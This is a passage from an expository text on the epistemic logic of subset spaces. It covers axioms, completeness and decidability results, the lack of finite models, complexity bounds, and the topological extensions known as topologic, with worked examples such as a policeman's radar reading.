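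Dabrowski and colleagues give a similar example in which a program computes a function f. The agent has so far seen f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, and her information state contains every function that agrees with this output. Let A be "f is the successor function". The successor function agrees with the output, so A is still possible and LA is true.

If f(2) is 7, more output could reveal it, so ◇K¬A is true. If f is the successor function, every later output agrees with A, so □LA is true. But infinitely many other functions also agree with any finite part of the output and differ from f later, so L¬A also remains true and ◇KA is false. In this model, □LA → A is valid and A → ◇KA is not, so A is refutable but not verifiable.

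This conclusion assumes that the agent can only watch the output. If she could also read the program, she might be able to prove that it computes the successor function. The model would then need information states for what she learns from the code.

Georgatos gives a similar example of a machine that emits the values of a function as binary digits. After the output 111, the agent cannot distinguish the function from the one that always gives 1, but she can if a 0 appears later.

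In this example, the information states that contain the actual stream form a single sequence, each smaller than the one before. If a 0 ever appears, an agent who keeps watching will see it. The policeman's possible readings are not nested like this. Both (46, 52) and (50, 56) are correct at 51, and neither contains the other, so what he learns depends on which reading he gets.

Searching a list works similarly. A set of numbers is *recursively enumerable* if a program can list its members, possibly without ever finishing. An agent watching the list will eventually see any number that is in the set, but she may wait forever without finding out that a number is not in it. Dabrowski and colleagues suggest that such sets satisfy the same sentences about knowledge as open sets do. Georgatos adds that limiting the agent's computing power gives further classes of this kind. For example, one could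 count only what algorithms can confirm in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Effort does not include the work of drawing conclusions. If φ is true throughout U and entails ψ, then Kψ is true at once, however difficult the proof. Georgatos replies that logical omniscience affects the framework "only in part". He argues that a finite amount of data often bears on only a few relevant sentences, and that one could treat deduction as part of the move to a smaller state. The first point does not change the clause for K, under which the agent still knows every consequence of her information. The second cannot work for purely logical consequences, because ψ is already true throughout U without any shrinking.

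◇KP means only that some possible information state would give the agent knowledge of P. It does not imply that she will make the effort to reach that state or that she would succeed. Georgatos assumes that information comes from outside and that the agent does not know which information will become available, if any. The choice of O matters here because including a set in O means assuming that an observation could yield it.

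◇ also does not measure how much effort is needed. If a binary stream contains a 0, "some effort would let the agent know that it does" is true whether the first 0 is the fourth digit or the millionth. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) adds costs to a related topological framework. In its version of the stream example, the cost of an observation is the number of digits the agent must watch. With a budget of ten, she can get evidence of a 0 in the first case but not in the second.

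Their operators carry a budget, so one sentence can express that ten digits are enough for evidence of φ and another that twenty are. The rule for combining budgets can also vary. Someone who needs one fact from the first ten digits of a stream and another from the first twenty has to observe only twenty digits, because the longer observation includes the shorter. In another of Majer and colleagues' examples, robots explore a network and spend energy on every path. Two separate explorations require a budget equal to the sum of their lengths, even if □ and ◇ would apply to the resulting information in exactly the same way.

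## Axioms for arbitrary subset spaces

The radar example uses open intervals, but the truth clauses for K and □ work with any family of information states. Dabrowski and colleagues give a short list of axioms and prove that it yields exactly the sentences that are true at every scenario of every subset model. They also prove that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is one of these, although some sentences are true only in infinite subset models.

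### The axioms

| Group | Axioms | Why they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | All tautologies, including those built from sentences with K and □ | ¬ and ∧ have their usual meaning |
| S5 for K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), Kφ → φ, Kφ → KKφ, Lφ → KLφ | Kφ has the same truth value at every world in U |
| S4 for □ | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), □φ → φ, □φ → □□φ | Every set includes itself, and a subset of a subset of U is a subset of U |
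| Persistence of atoms | (A → □A) ∧ (¬A → □¬A), for atomic A only | The truth of A depends only on the world |
| Cross axiom | K□φ → □Kφ | See below |

There are three rules of inference. From φ → ψ and φ one may infer ψ, and from a theorem φ one may infer Kφ and □φ.

Unlike the interior operator ★, K satisfies axiom 5, here in the form Lφ → KLφ.

The cross axiom is the only one that links the two operators for every sentence φ. By this axiom, if the agent knows that φ will hold however much more she learns, then she will know φ however much more she learns. To prove it, suppose K□φ is true at (x, U), and let V be any information state that contains x and lies inside U. Take any world y in V. Since y is also in U, □φ is true at (y, U), so φ is true at (y, V). This holds for every y in V, so Kφ is true at (x, V). Since V was arbitrary, □Kφ is true at (x, U).

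The persistence and cross axioms imply that an agent never loses knowledge of an atomic fact A. From the persistence axiom, A → □A, the rules for K yield KA → K□A. The cross axiom is K□A → □KA, so KA → □KA.

The converse, □Kφ → K□φ, is not valid. Suppose there are two worlds, x and y, and two information states, {x, y} and {y}. Let A be true only at x, and let φ be LA. If x is the actual world, the agent can never leave the state {x, y}, where LA is true at both worlds, so □KLA is true. But if y were the actual world, she could move to {y}, where LA is false. She cannot rule out y, so K□LA is false. Similarly, when a car is doing exactly 50, the policeman can never rule out that it is speeding, but he does not know that he never can.

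### Why substitution fails

In most modal logics, replacing an atomic sentence in a theorem with any other sentence gives another theorem. Krommes (2020) points out in *The Complexity of the Product Logics K4×S5 and S4×S5* that the persistence axiom prevents this here. A → □A is an axiom for atomic A, but replacing A with LA gives LA → □LA, which is false at y in the two-world model when the state is {x, y}.

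The converse of the cross axiom, □KA → K□A, is provable for atomic A, since □KA entails KA and A entails □A. As we have just seen, it fails when LA replaces A. Atomic sentences in this logic therefore stand for facts about the world, not for arbitrary sentences, and a general law needs a proof that covers every φ.

The axioms also do not guarantee that the agent can combine observations. Suppose the worlds are x, y and z, and the information states are {x, y, z}, {x, y} and {x, z}. Let A be true at x and y, and B at x and z. At x, the agent could come to know either A or B, but not both, because {x} is not an information state. So ◇KA ∧ ◇KB → ◇K(A ∧ B) is not a theorem.

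On an arbitrary subset space, the interior semantics makes ★φ true at x whenever some information state contains x and lies inside φ. The same example shows that the conjunction law for ★ can then fail, so S4 is too strong. Zhong (2025), in *On Modal Logics of Subset Spaces*, finds the minimal logic of ★ alone on all subset spaces and proves that S4, S5 and other familiar systems are sound and complete for various narrower classes.

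### Building a model in stages

The axioms are complete if every *consistent* sentence, one whose negation they do not prove, is true at some scenario. Every consistent sentence belongs to a *complete theory*, a consistent set of sentences that contains either φ or ¬φ for every φ. Completeness therefore follows if, for each complete theory T, all of T is true at some scenario.

Modal logicians usually prove completeness with a *canonical model*, whose worlds are the complete theories. A theory S is L-accessible from T if Lφ is in T for every φ in S, and ◇-accessible if ◇φ is in T for every φ in S. Each theory is then true at itself. This construction works here too, but it produces a relational model, not a subset space. A complete theory describes a scenario but does not determine which world and which set make it up. Dabrowski and colleagues know of no way to choose a family of sets of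 theories that would give the completeness proof.

One obstacle is that two different theories can each be ◇-accessible from the other. In a subset space, if an agent could move by effort from U to V and back, each set would include the other, so U and V would be the same set, with the same sentences true at x.

Dabrowski and colleagues instead build the worlds and sets in stages, with finitely many of each at every stage. Every pair of a world and a set containing it has a *target theory*, the complete theory that should be true at that pair in the finished model. Within a set, the targets of any two worlds must be L-accessible from each other. If a world x is in both a set U and a subset V of U, its target at V must be ◇-accessible from its target at U.

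The first stage has one set with two worlds, and T is the target at one of them, x₀. The second world only simplifies the proof. Each later stage fills one gap of one of the following kinds.

- *A missing world.* Lφ is in the target at (x, U), so φ should be true somewhere in U. Add a new world y to U and to every set that includes U, and give y a target at U that contains φ.
- *A missing set.* ◇φ is in the target at (x, U), so φ should be true at x in some state inside U. Add a new set {x, y}, where y is a new world, and give both worlds a target there that contains φ. Also add y to U and to every set that includes U, with the same targets as x.

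In the second case, {x, y} differs from all the earlier sets because y is a new world. U always has another world besides x and y, so {x, y} is strictly smaller than U.

The first case needs the cross axiom because y must also have a target at every set larger than U. Let W be the next larger set. The target of x at W leads by ◇ to the target of x at U, which leads by L to the target of y at U. The dual form of the cross axiom, ◇Lφ → L◇φ, then guarantees a theory that is L-accessible from the target of x at W and leads by ◇ to the target of y at U. This theory becomes the target of y at W, and the same argument gives y a target at the next larger set. The sets that include U form a single chain, so the construction never has to meet the conditions of two unrelated larger sets at once.

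Suppose T contains P, ¬KP and ◇KP, as it would for a policeman who does not yet know that a car doing 51 is speeding. Because ¬KP is equivalent to L¬P, one stage adds a world where P is false. Because T contains ◇KP, another stage adds a smaller set that contains x₀ and a copy of x₀, with KP in both targets.

Filling one gap can create others, so the construction usually continues forever, on a schedule that eventually fills every gap. The finished model contains the worlds and sets from every stage. By the persistence axiom, all the targets of a given world contain the same atomic sentences, so they determine a valuation. An induction on the length of sentences shows that a sentence is true at a scenario exactly when it is in the target there. In particular, every sentence in T is true at x₀ and the largest set.

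The theorem also implies compactness: if every finite subset of a set of sentences is true at some scenario, then so is the whole set. The sets in this construction need not be closed under intersections or unions, so the theorem does not give the logic of topological spaces, which needs further axioms.

This argument shows that every valid sentence has a proof, but it does not construct one. Elbl's *A cut-free sequent calculus for the logic of subset spaces* gives a second completeness proof that does construct one. The method searches for a scenario where the sentence is false, adding worlds and information states as needed. If every branch of the search reaches a contradiction, the branches together form a proof of the sentence. Otherwise, some branch describes a countermodel.

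For the cross axiom, the search assumes that K□φ is true and □Kφ false at (x, U). Then some smaller state V around x contains a world y such that φ is false at (y, V). One of Elbl's rules places y in U as well, so □φ is true at (y, U). It follows that φ is true at (y, V), which is a contradiction. The search finds a proof of every valid sentence, but it can run forever on a sentence that is not valid, so it is not a decision procedure.

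### A sentence with only infinite models

A logic has the *finite model property* if every sentence that is true in some model is also true in a finite one. Subset-space logic does not have this property. Consider sentences of the form

□◇φ ∧ □◇¬φ

This means that however much the agent learns, she could still learn something that would make φ true and something that would make it false. Suppose such a sentence is true at (x, U) in a finite model. The model has finitely many information states, so some state V contains x, lies inside U, and has no smaller state containing x inside it. Because □◇φ is true at (x, U), ◇φ is true at (x, V). The only state the agent can reach from V is V itself, so φ is true at (x, V). By the same reasoning, ¬φ is true there too, which is impossible.

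It remains to find a φ for which the sentence is true somewhere. An atomic sentence never changes its truth value as the agent learns more, and KP changes at most once, so neither will do. Krommes simplifies an example from Dabrowski and colleagues and uses a sentence equivalent to the negation of

φ = L(A ∧ □LB)

Here φ means that, for all the agent knows, A is true and no further effort would rule out B. Swapping φ and ¬φ makes no difference to the conjunction above.

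For an infinite model, let the worlds be x, a₁, a₂, a₃, … and b₁, b₂, b₃, …. A is true at every aₙ, and B is true only at x. The agent starts with all the worlds and removes b₁, then a₁, then b₂, then a₂, and so on. The starting set, every set that remains after a removal, and each pair {aₙ, bₙ} are information states.

As long as aₙ and bₙ both remain, an agent at aₙ could move to the state {aₙ, bₙ}, which excludes x and so rules out B. Once bₙ is gone, this pair no longer lies inside her state, and every state she could still reach from aₙ contains x, so no effort at aₙ would rule out B. So φ is true exactly when some aₙ remains without its partner bₙ. It is false at the start, becomes true when she removes b₁, false when she removes a₁, and continues to alternate. If x is the actual world, she can never move to one of the pairs, so □◇φ ∧ □◇¬φ is true at x from the start.

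This model also shows how two theories can be ◇-accessible from each other. After she removes b₁ and a₁, the rest of the model looks like the original with the numbering shifted by one. The same complete theory is therefore true at x before the first removal and after the second, but a different one is true in between.

### Decidability through finite cross axiom models

Dabrowski and colleagues get around the lack of finite models with a broader class of models. A *cross axiom model* has nodes instead of pairs of worlds and sets. One relation between nodes interprets K and must be an equivalence relation. The other interprets □ and must be reflexive and transitive, and atomic sentences must keep their truth values along it. The two relations must also have the *cross property*: if effort leads from i to j, and k is equivalent to j, then effort leads to k from some node equivalent to i.

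Every subset model becomes a cross axiom model when its scenarios are taken as the nodes. Scenarios that share an information state form an equivalence class, called a *cloud* in *EXPSPACE-Completeness of the Logics K4 × S5 and S4 × S5* (Hertling and Krommes, 2019). But not every cross axiom model comes from a subset space, because effort in such a model can lead from one node to another and back.

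As Krommes shows, her sentence has a finite cross axiom model. Six nodes in three clouds are enough.

| Cloud | Node | True atom | Effort leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | B | c, c′ |
| 1 | d | A | d, d′, s, e |
| 2 | c′ | B | c, c′ |
| 2 | d′ | A | d, d′, s, e |
| 2 | s | A | s |
| 3 | e | A | e |

In cloud 2, A is true at s, and effort from s leads only back to s. B is true elsewhere in that cloud, so φ is true. In cloud 1, A is true only at d, and effort can lead from d to e, in a cloud where B is false everywhere, so φ is false in cloud 1. Since effort leads from c to c′ and back, □◇φ ∧ □◇¬φ is true at c. In a subset space, c and c′ would have to be the same world in two information states that include each other, so φ could not differ between them.

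Any sentence true at some node of a finite cross axiom model is also true at some scenario of a subset model, though perhaps only an infinite one. The axioms are sound for cross axiom models, so such a sentence is consistent, and every consistent sentence has a subset model by the completeness theorem.

It remains to show that every consistent sentence has a finite cross axiom model. Dabrowski and colleagues use *filtration*, a standard method that merges worlds when they agree on a chosen set of sentences. Given a sentence ψ, they form a finite set Σ from its subsentences, their negations, conjunctions of these, and those conjunctions with L in front. They then take the canonical model and merge any two theories that contain the same members of Σ. If Σ has N members, at most 2ᴺ nodes remain. One merged node is accessible from another if some theory in the first is accessible from some theory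 in the second.

The members of Σ that begin with L ensure that if one theory in a merged node has L-access to another merged node, every theory in that node does. The merged relation for K is therefore still an equivalence relation, and the cross property still holds. It is harder to show that the relation for effort is still transitive. Effort may lead from a theory in the first node to one in the second, and from a different theory in the second node to one in the third. The two theories in the second node contain the same members of Σ but may differ on other sentences.

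Dabrowski and colleagues deal with this by joining two models, one containing a step from the first node's description to the second's, and the other a step from the second's to the third's. They add arrows from the first model into the second wherever the nodes agree on Σ, and prove that this doesn't change the truth value of any sentence in Σ. The joined model contains a step from the first description to the third, which proves transitivity.

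The size of the merged model has an upper bound that can be computed from ψ. An algorithm can therefore decide whether ψ is true in any subset model by checking every cross axiom model up to that size.

### How hard the decision is

The bound on the number of nodes is doubly exponential in the length of the sentence, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a model and check it in at most doubly exponential time, which was the best known upper limit on the problem's difficulty before 2019. The best known lower limit was PSPACE-hardness, which means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

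Hertling and Krommes closed this gap by proving that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with exponential memory and that every problem solvable with that much memory reduces to it. Exponential memory is provably more powerful than polynomial memory, so no algorithm can decide every sentence using memory polynomial in its length. By comparison, the problem is NP-complete for S5 alone and PSPACE-complete for S4 alone.

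They prove the same result for S4 × S5, a related logic that also contains the converse of the cross axiom, so dropping the converse does not make the problem easier in this sense. This is somewhat disappointing for the original project, since Dabrowski and colleagues expected a less expressive language to have lower complexity. Their logic is still much easier than full first-order logic, which is undecidable. The result also concerns the worst case, and the sentences used to prove it are nothing like those in an elementary topology proof.

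Krommes describes an algorithm that decides a sentence of length n using memory on the order of n·2²ⁿ. It tries to build a cross axiom model from whole clouds. A node is a set of subsentences that could be true together, and a cloud is a collection of nodes in which every sentence of the form Lχ already has a node where χ is true. That leaves only the sentences of the form ◇χ. For each one, the algorithm first checks whether effort could lead back to a cloud on the current path. If not, it tries the possible new clouds one at a time.

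There can be doubly exponentially many clouds, but the algorithm needs to store only the current path, and Krommes proves that this fits into exponential memory. The backward steps allow the search to stop. They would be impossible in a search for a subset model, where effort can never return the agent to a larger state.

To prove the lower bound, Hertling and Krommes show how to write a sentence that describes a computation of an *alternating* Turing machine. Some configurations of such a machine accept if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and others accept only if every possible next step does. Alternating machines can solve in exponential time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential memory. In the sentence's models, each cloud represents one configuration, and effort leads from one configuration to the next.

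A configuration has to change, but atomic sentences keep their truth values under effort. Hertling and Krommes solve this problem with sentences of the form L(A ∧ □LB), the φ of the infinite model above. Such a sentence has the same truth value throughout a cloud, but that value can switch back and forth as the information state shrinks. They call these sentences *shared variables*.

A sentence describing a binary counter shows how shared variables work with ordinary atoms. Suppose three shared variables represent the binary number 011 in some cloud. The sentence requires the cloud to have another node where three ordinary atoms represent the next number, 100. Effort from that node must then lead to a cloud where the shared variables match the atoms. Effort cannot change the atoms, so the shared variables in the new cloud must represent 100. With 30 bits instead of three, a fairly short sentence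 forces a model to have more than a billion clouds.

The machine's tape can have exponentially many cells, too many to store in each cloud. Each cloud therefore records only the time, the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head, the symbol under the head and the symbol it has just written. When the head returns to a cell, the symbol under it must be the one the machine last wrote there, perhaps many steps earlier. By the cross property, a node in the new cloud has a predecessor in every earlier cloud on the path, with the same true atoms. These atoms record the cell's position and the time just after the head's previous visit. In the earlier cloud with that time, the sentence requires the atoms for the current symbol to match the symbol just written. These symbol atoms have the same values in the new cloud because atoms persist.

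## What topological structure adds to the logic

The axioms for subset spaces are valid for any family of information states, even if the agent can make either of two observations but cannot combine them. In a topological space she can always combine them, because open sets are closed under intersection. Open sets are also closed under union. Each of these closure conditions makes more sentences valid, and adding one axiom for each gives the complete logic of topological spaces. If the family is only required to be closed under intersection, no finite list of axioms is complete.

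### Intersections and unions of evidence

An agent can combine two observations into their intersection only if making one does not prevent the other. A laboratory with one small sample may be able to run either of two tests but not both, because each test uses up the sample.

A union is less informative than the states it comes from. Georgatos justifies including unions by assuming that two states of knowledge have an earlier state from which the agent could have reached either. If a colleague took the reading and remembers only that it was (46, 49) or (51, 56), the policeman is in the state (46, 49) ∪ (51, 56), although no single radar reading would produce that state.

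The main classes of subset spaces differ in which combinations they require.

| Class | Condition on the information states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | If x is in both U and V, some state contains x and lies inside both | The plane and all open discs in it |
| Intersection | If U and V overlap, U ∩ V is a state | Open intervals of speeds |
| Lattice | U ∪ V is a state as well | Finite unions of open intervals |
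| Topological | Every union of states is a state as well | All nonempty open sets of speeds |

Every point in the overlap of two discs has a small disc around it that lies inside both, although the overlap itself is usually not a disc. Directed spaces therefore let the agent use two observations together even if no state matches their combined content exactly.

### Weak directedness

The simplest new axiom is *weak directedness*:

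◇□φ → □◇φ

If the agent could reach a state after which φ stays true, then she could still reach a state where φ is true, whatever she learns first. This is axiom .2 with □ in place of the knowledge operator.

To prove that ◇□φ → □◇φ is valid in directed spaces, suppose ◇□φ is true at (x, U). Then some state V contains x, lies inside U, and makes □φ true at x. Let V′ be any other state that contains x and lies inside U. Some state W contains x and lies inside both V and V′. Since W lies inside V, φ is true at (x, W). Since W also lies inside V′, ◇φ is true at (x, V′). Hence □◇φ is true at (x, U).

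The axiom fails in the earlier space with worlds x, y and z. An agent at x can move to {x, y} and know A, or to {x, z} and know B, but she cannot do both. In {x, y} she knows A permanently, and in {x, z} she can never know it. So ◇□KA is true at x, but □◇KA is false.

The weak directedness axiom also implies ◇KA ∧ ◇KB → ◇K(A ∧ B) for atomic A and B, which fails in this space. The axiom is equivalent to ◇□φ ∧ ◇□ψ → ◇□(φ ∧ ψ). Knowledge of an atomic fact is never lost, so ◇KA entails ◇□KA, and likewise for B. It follows that ◇□(KA ∧ KB), so the agent can come to know A and B together.

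### A counterexample with five worlds

Dabrowski and colleagues show that weak directedness does not yield every valid sentence of intersection spaces. Their counterexample has five worlds, here called a, c, d, z₁ and z₂, and five information states:

- the set of all five worlds,
- {a, c, z₁} and {a, d, z₂},
- {a, z₁} and {a, z₂}.

The atomic sentence C is true only at c, D only at d, Z at z₁ and z₂, and another atom only at a. This is not an intersection space, because the intersection of {a, z₁} and {a, z₂} is {a}, which is not a state.

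Weak directedness is still valid here. From any scenario, the agent can shrink her state to a minimal one, meaning that no smaller state contains the actual world. Every world has exactly one minimal state except a, which has two, {a, z₁} and {a, z₂}. These differ only in the name of the second world, so the same sentences are true at a in both. So if the agent can make φ permanently true, φ is true at the actual world in all its minimal states, and she can reach one of these whatever she learns first.

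Now let α be LC ∧ ¬LD, meaning that C is still possible and D is not, and let β be LD ∧ ¬LC. At a, with all five worlds still open, the following sentence is true:

◇α ∧ ◇β ∧ K□LZ ∧ K(Z → ¬(◇α ∧ ◇β))

The agent can reach α by moving to {a, c, z₁} and β by moving to {a, d, z₂}. She knows that no effort would rule out Z, because every state contains z₁ or z₂. She also knows that if Z is true, she cannot have both options, because she can never reach β at z₁ or α at z₂.

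No intersection space makes this sentence true. Suppose one did, and let U and V be the states where α and β hold. Their intersection contains the actual world, so it is a state. By K□LZ, it contains some world z where Z is true. But z is in both U and V, so an agent at z could reach either α or β, which contradicts the last part of the sentence.

The negation of the sentence is thus valid in intersection spaces. It cannot be proved from the subset-space axioms and weak directedness, because it is not valid in the five-world space, where all of those axioms are valid.

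### Sliding axioms and the solution for directed spaces

The argument against the five-world space moves from the actual world to another world in the same intersection. Dabrowski and colleagues turn this step into a family of *sliding axioms*. The simplest form is:

(◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇φₙ ∧ □◇Lψ) → L(◇(Lφ₁ ∧ ◇ψ) ∧ … ∧ ◇(Lφₙ ∧ ◇ψ))

For the proof, choose states U₁, …, Uₙ around x where φ₁, …, φₙ are true. Their intersection is a state around x, so □◇Lψ guarantees a smaller state V around x that contains a world y with ψ true at (y, V). An agent at y can move to any Uᵢ, where Lφᵢ is true at y because φᵢ is true at x. From there she can move to V, where ψ is true at y. The axiom fails at a in the five-world space when α, β and Z replace φ₁, φ₂ and ψ.

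The general version covers any finite pattern of nested and overlapping states, such as two states with a third inside both. Under suitable conditions, a pattern around x must recur around another world y, and the axiom also specifies which of a chosen finite set of sentences are true at y in each state. Dabrowski and colleagues proved that these axioms are sound but could not prove them complete, and they left open how to axiomatise intersection spaces.

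Weiss (1999), in *Completeness of Certain Bimodal Logics for Subset Spaces*, solved the problem with a simpler family, one axiom Mₙ for each positive integer n:

(□L◇φ ∧ ◇Kψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇Kψₙ) → L(◇φ ∧ ◇Kψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇Kψₙ)

The soundness proof takes, for each ψᵢ, a state where the agent would know ψᵢ, and again uses a state W contained in all of them. The formula ◇φ is true at some world y in W. An agent at y could also reach each of the chosen states, and she would know the corresponding ψᵢ there because knowledge is the same throughout a state.

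Weiss proved that the subset-space axioms, weak directedness and all the Mₙ are together complete for directed spaces. The proof starts from the canonical relational model, where effort can lead from one theory to another and back. It then expands it into a model where effort never returns to an earlier state, so that the pieces can serve as sets.

No finite list of axioms can replace the family. Weiss shows this by generalising the five-world space. For each n, the worlds are a, z₁, …, zₙ and c₁, …, cₙ, with an atom Cᵢ true only at cᵢ and Z true at every zⱼ. The states are the set of all worlds, every set {a, zⱼ, cᵢ} with i ≠ j, every pair {a, zⱼ} and every singleton {cᵢ}.

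Let γᵢ mean that Cᵢ is possible and every other C is ruled out. An agent at a can reach each of γ₁, …, γₙ. An agent at zⱼ can reach all of them except γⱼ, because {a, zⱼ, cⱼ} is not a state. Mₙ therefore fails, since an agent cannot reach all n from any world where Z is true. But for any n − 1 of them, there is some zⱼ from which an agent can reach each one, and Weiss proves that every axiom in the family before Mₙ is valid in this space. A finite complete list of axioms would follow from finitely many of the Mₙ, so it would be valid in one of these spaces where a later axiom fails. The list therefore could not be complete.

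Weiss and Parikh (2002) published the result for directed spaces in an article with the same title. Weiss separately extended it to intersection spaces by proving that for every directed space, there is an intersection space with the same theory. Both classes therefore have the same logic. Weiss's dissertation leaves open whether this logic is decidable.

### The union axiom and topologic

For spaces that are also closed under union, Dabrowski and colleagues add the *union axiom*:

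(◇φ ∧ L◇ψ) → ◇(◇φ ∧ L◇ψ ∧ K◇L(φ ∨ ψ))

Suppose the left side is true at (x, W). Then W contains a state U around x such that φ is true at (x, U), and a state V around some world y such that ψ is true at (y, V). The union T of U and V is a state around x inside W. At (x, T), the agent can still move to U, so ◇φ is true. L◇ψ is also true, because y is in T and an agent there could move to V. Every world in T is in U or V. An agent at a world in U could move to U, where Lφ is true, and an agent at a world in V could move to V, where Lψ is true, so K◇L(φ ∨ ψ) is true at (x, T) as well.

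The radar example shows what the axiom rules out. Let P again be "the car is doing over 50", and let E be "the car is doing exactly 50". Suppose the car is doing 51 and the policeman's state is (46, 56). If his states must be intervals, he cannot rule out E without finding out whether the car is speeding, because every interval with speeds on both sides of 50 contains 50. If unions of intervals are allowed, he can do so by moving to (48, 49) ∪ (50.5, 51.5). Open intervals therefore satisfy weak directedness and every Mₙ but not the union axiom.

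The subset-space axioms, weak directedness and the union axiom together form *topologic*. Georgatos uses a different union axiom but obtains the same theorems:

(◇(Kφ ∧ ψ) ∧ L◇(Kφ ∧ χ)) → ◇(K◇φ ∧ ◇ψ ∧ L◇χ)

Dabrowski and colleagues, and independently Georgatos, proved that topologic is complete for topological spaces. It is also complete for lattice spaces, so the difference between finite and infinite unions does not affect which sentences are valid. Georgatos also proved the stronger result, conjectured by Moss and Parikh, that a topology and any basis of it closed under finite unions make the same sentences valid. For speeds, finite unions of open intervals are therefore enough.

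### The world and the information state

The completeness proofs rely on separating what a sentence expresses about the world from what it expresses about the agent's information. Sentences that are only about the world are called bi-persistent. A sentence φ is bi-persistent in a class of spaces if ◇φ → □φ is valid in that class.

Atomic sentences are bi-persistent, and so are their negations and conjunctions. In directed spaces, ◇Kφ is also bi-persistent whenever φ is. Suppose the agent could reach a state V where she knows φ, but moves to a different state U′ instead. Some state around the actual world lies inside both V and U′, and she would know φ there, so ◇Kφ is still true. It also cannot change from false to true, because she could already reach any state that she can reach later. Without directedness, this result can fail. In the space with worlds x, y and z, ◇KA is true at x at first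 but becomes false if the agent moves to {x, z}.

A *world sentence* is any sentence built from atoms using ¬, ∧ and the combination ◇K. In a topological space, each world sentence defines a fixed set of worlds, obtained from the atomic propositions by taking complements, intersections and interiors.

Georgatos's normal form theorem states that topologic proves every sentence equivalent to a disjunction of sentences of the form

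π ∧ Kπ′ ∧ Lπ₁ ∧ … ∧ Lπₙ

where π, π′ and π₁, …, πₙ are all world sentences. The part π depends only on the actual world. The rest depends only on the information state, which must lie inside the set defined by π′ and meet each of the sets defined by π₁, …, πₙ.

The proof works by induction on how the sentence is built. L causes little difficulty, because the K and L parts already have the same truth value throughout the state, so putting L in front only changes π to Lπ. The main case is ◇, where the rule is:

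◇(π ∧ Kπ′ ∧ Lπ₁ ∧ … ∧ Lπₙ) ↔ π ∧ ◇Kπ′ ∧ L(π₁ ∧ ◇Kπ′) ∧ … ∧ L(πₙ ∧ ◇Kπ′)

For the right-to-left direction, the agent needs a single smaller state where π′ is true throughout and each πᵢ is true somewhere. By ◇Kπ′, the actual world has a state around it where π′ is true throughout. For each πᵢ, some world where πᵢ is true also has such a state around it. The union of all these states is the one she needs.

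For example, "the policeman could rule out exactly 50 without finding out whether the car is speeding" is ◇(K¬E ∧ LP ∧ L¬P). The rule turns this into:

◇K¬E ∧ L(P ∧ ◇K¬E) ∧ L(¬P ∧ ◇K¬E)

On the line, ◇K¬E is true at every speed except 50. So the sentence is true exactly when the actual speed is not 50 and the policeman's state includes speeds above and below 50.

Georgatos points out that, by this theorem, topologic needs □ only in the combination ◇K. This is not true of arbitrary subset spaces, where what the agent could learn at a world can depend on what she has already observed.

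### From S4 to topologic

World sentences are also the sentences of S4 in another notation. The translation from S4 leaves atoms, ¬ and ∧ unchanged and replaces each ★ with ◇K, so ★A → ★★A becomes ◇KA → ◇K◇KA. Dabrowski and colleagues prove that a sentence is provable in S4 exactly when its translation is provable in topologic. The subset-space axioms and weak directedness are enough to prove the translation of every S4 theorem, so adding the union axiom yields no new theorems among the world sentences.

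This connection leads to a short completeness proof. Let T be a complete theory of topologic. We need a scenario in which every sentence of T is true.

1. Take as worlds all the complete theories of world sentences. Through the translation, these are the worlds of the canonical model of S4.
2. Let y be accessible from x if y contains π whenever x contains ◇Kπ. The open sets are the upward-closed sets of this relation. A world sentence is then true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world's theory.
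3. Let x be the set of world sentences in T. Let U contain every world y such that T contains Lπ for each π in y.

U contains x, because π entails Lπ, and the axioms also imply that U is open. Each world sentence π is true at (x, U) exactly when it is in T, and the definition of U ensures the same for Kπ and Lπ. By the normal form theorem, these sentences determine the truth value of every other sentence, so T is true at (x, U).

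The canonical model in this proof is an Alexandrov space, where even infinite intersections of open sets are open. Topologic is therefore complete for these spaces too. Georgatos's own canonical model leads to a proof that topologic is also complete if the information states are the closed sets of a topology instead of the open ones.

Unlike the logic of arbitrary subset spaces, topologic has the finite model property. Georgatos proved this first, and Dabrowski and colleagues derive it from the finite model property of S4. Suppose π ∧ Kπ′ ∧ Lπ₁ ∧ … ∧ Lπₙ is consistent. Then π ∧ ◇Kπ′ is consistent and translates into S4, so it is true at some world of a finite topological space, and π′ is true throughout some open set around that world. The same argument gives a finite space and an open set for each πᵢ. We form the disjoint union of these n + 1 spaces and use the union of the chosen open sets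 as the information state. World sentences keep their truth values, so the original sentence is true in this finite space.

Topologic is therefore decidable. One can search for a proof of a sentence and for a finite counterexample at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed. Georgatos also gives a computable bound on the size of the counterexample.

### Every sentence eventually settles

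Topologic proves the converse of weak directedness:

□◇φ → ◇□φ

Equivalently, ◇(□φ ∨ □¬φ) is a theorem, so the agent can always reach a state after which φ never changes its truth value. This is easy to see in an Alexandrov space, where every world has a smallest information state. It is surprising on the real line, where every interval around 51 contains a smaller one and the agent can go on learning forever. Dabrowski and colleagues derive the theorem indirectly, from its validity in Alexandrov spaces and the completeness of topologic for those spaces. They knew of no completely elementary proof for lattice spaces.

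Georgatos's *partition theorem* explains why sentences settle in topological spaces. For every sentence φ and every topological model, there is a finite list of open sets, closed under intersection, that sorts the information states into classes. Two states are in the same class if they lie inside exactly the same sets on the list. If two states in the same class both contain a given world, φ has the same truth value at that world in both states.

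For "the policeman cannot tell whether the car is speeding", LP ∧ L¬P, the list can consist of X, (0, 50), (50, ∞) and the empty set. The sentence is false in every state inside (0, 50) or (50, ∞) and true in all others. If a state lies inside a set on the list, every smaller state does too, so the agent can move to a new class only finitely many times as she learns more. Once she reaches a state around the actual world that lies inside as many sets on the list as possible, the truth value of φ can no longer change.

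Georgatos suggests classifying sentences by the greatest number of times they can change their truth value. Bi-persistent sentences never change, and persistent ones change at most once.

In intersection spaces, some sentences can keep changing forever. A variant of the infinite model with worlds x, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … demonstrates this. As before, A is true at every aₙ and B only at x, and the agent removes b₁, a₁, b₂, a₂ and so on. The states are the sets left after each removal, the pairs {aₙ, bₙ} and, to close the family under intersection, the single worlds {aₙ}. Let

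φ = L(A ∧ □(KA ∨ LB))

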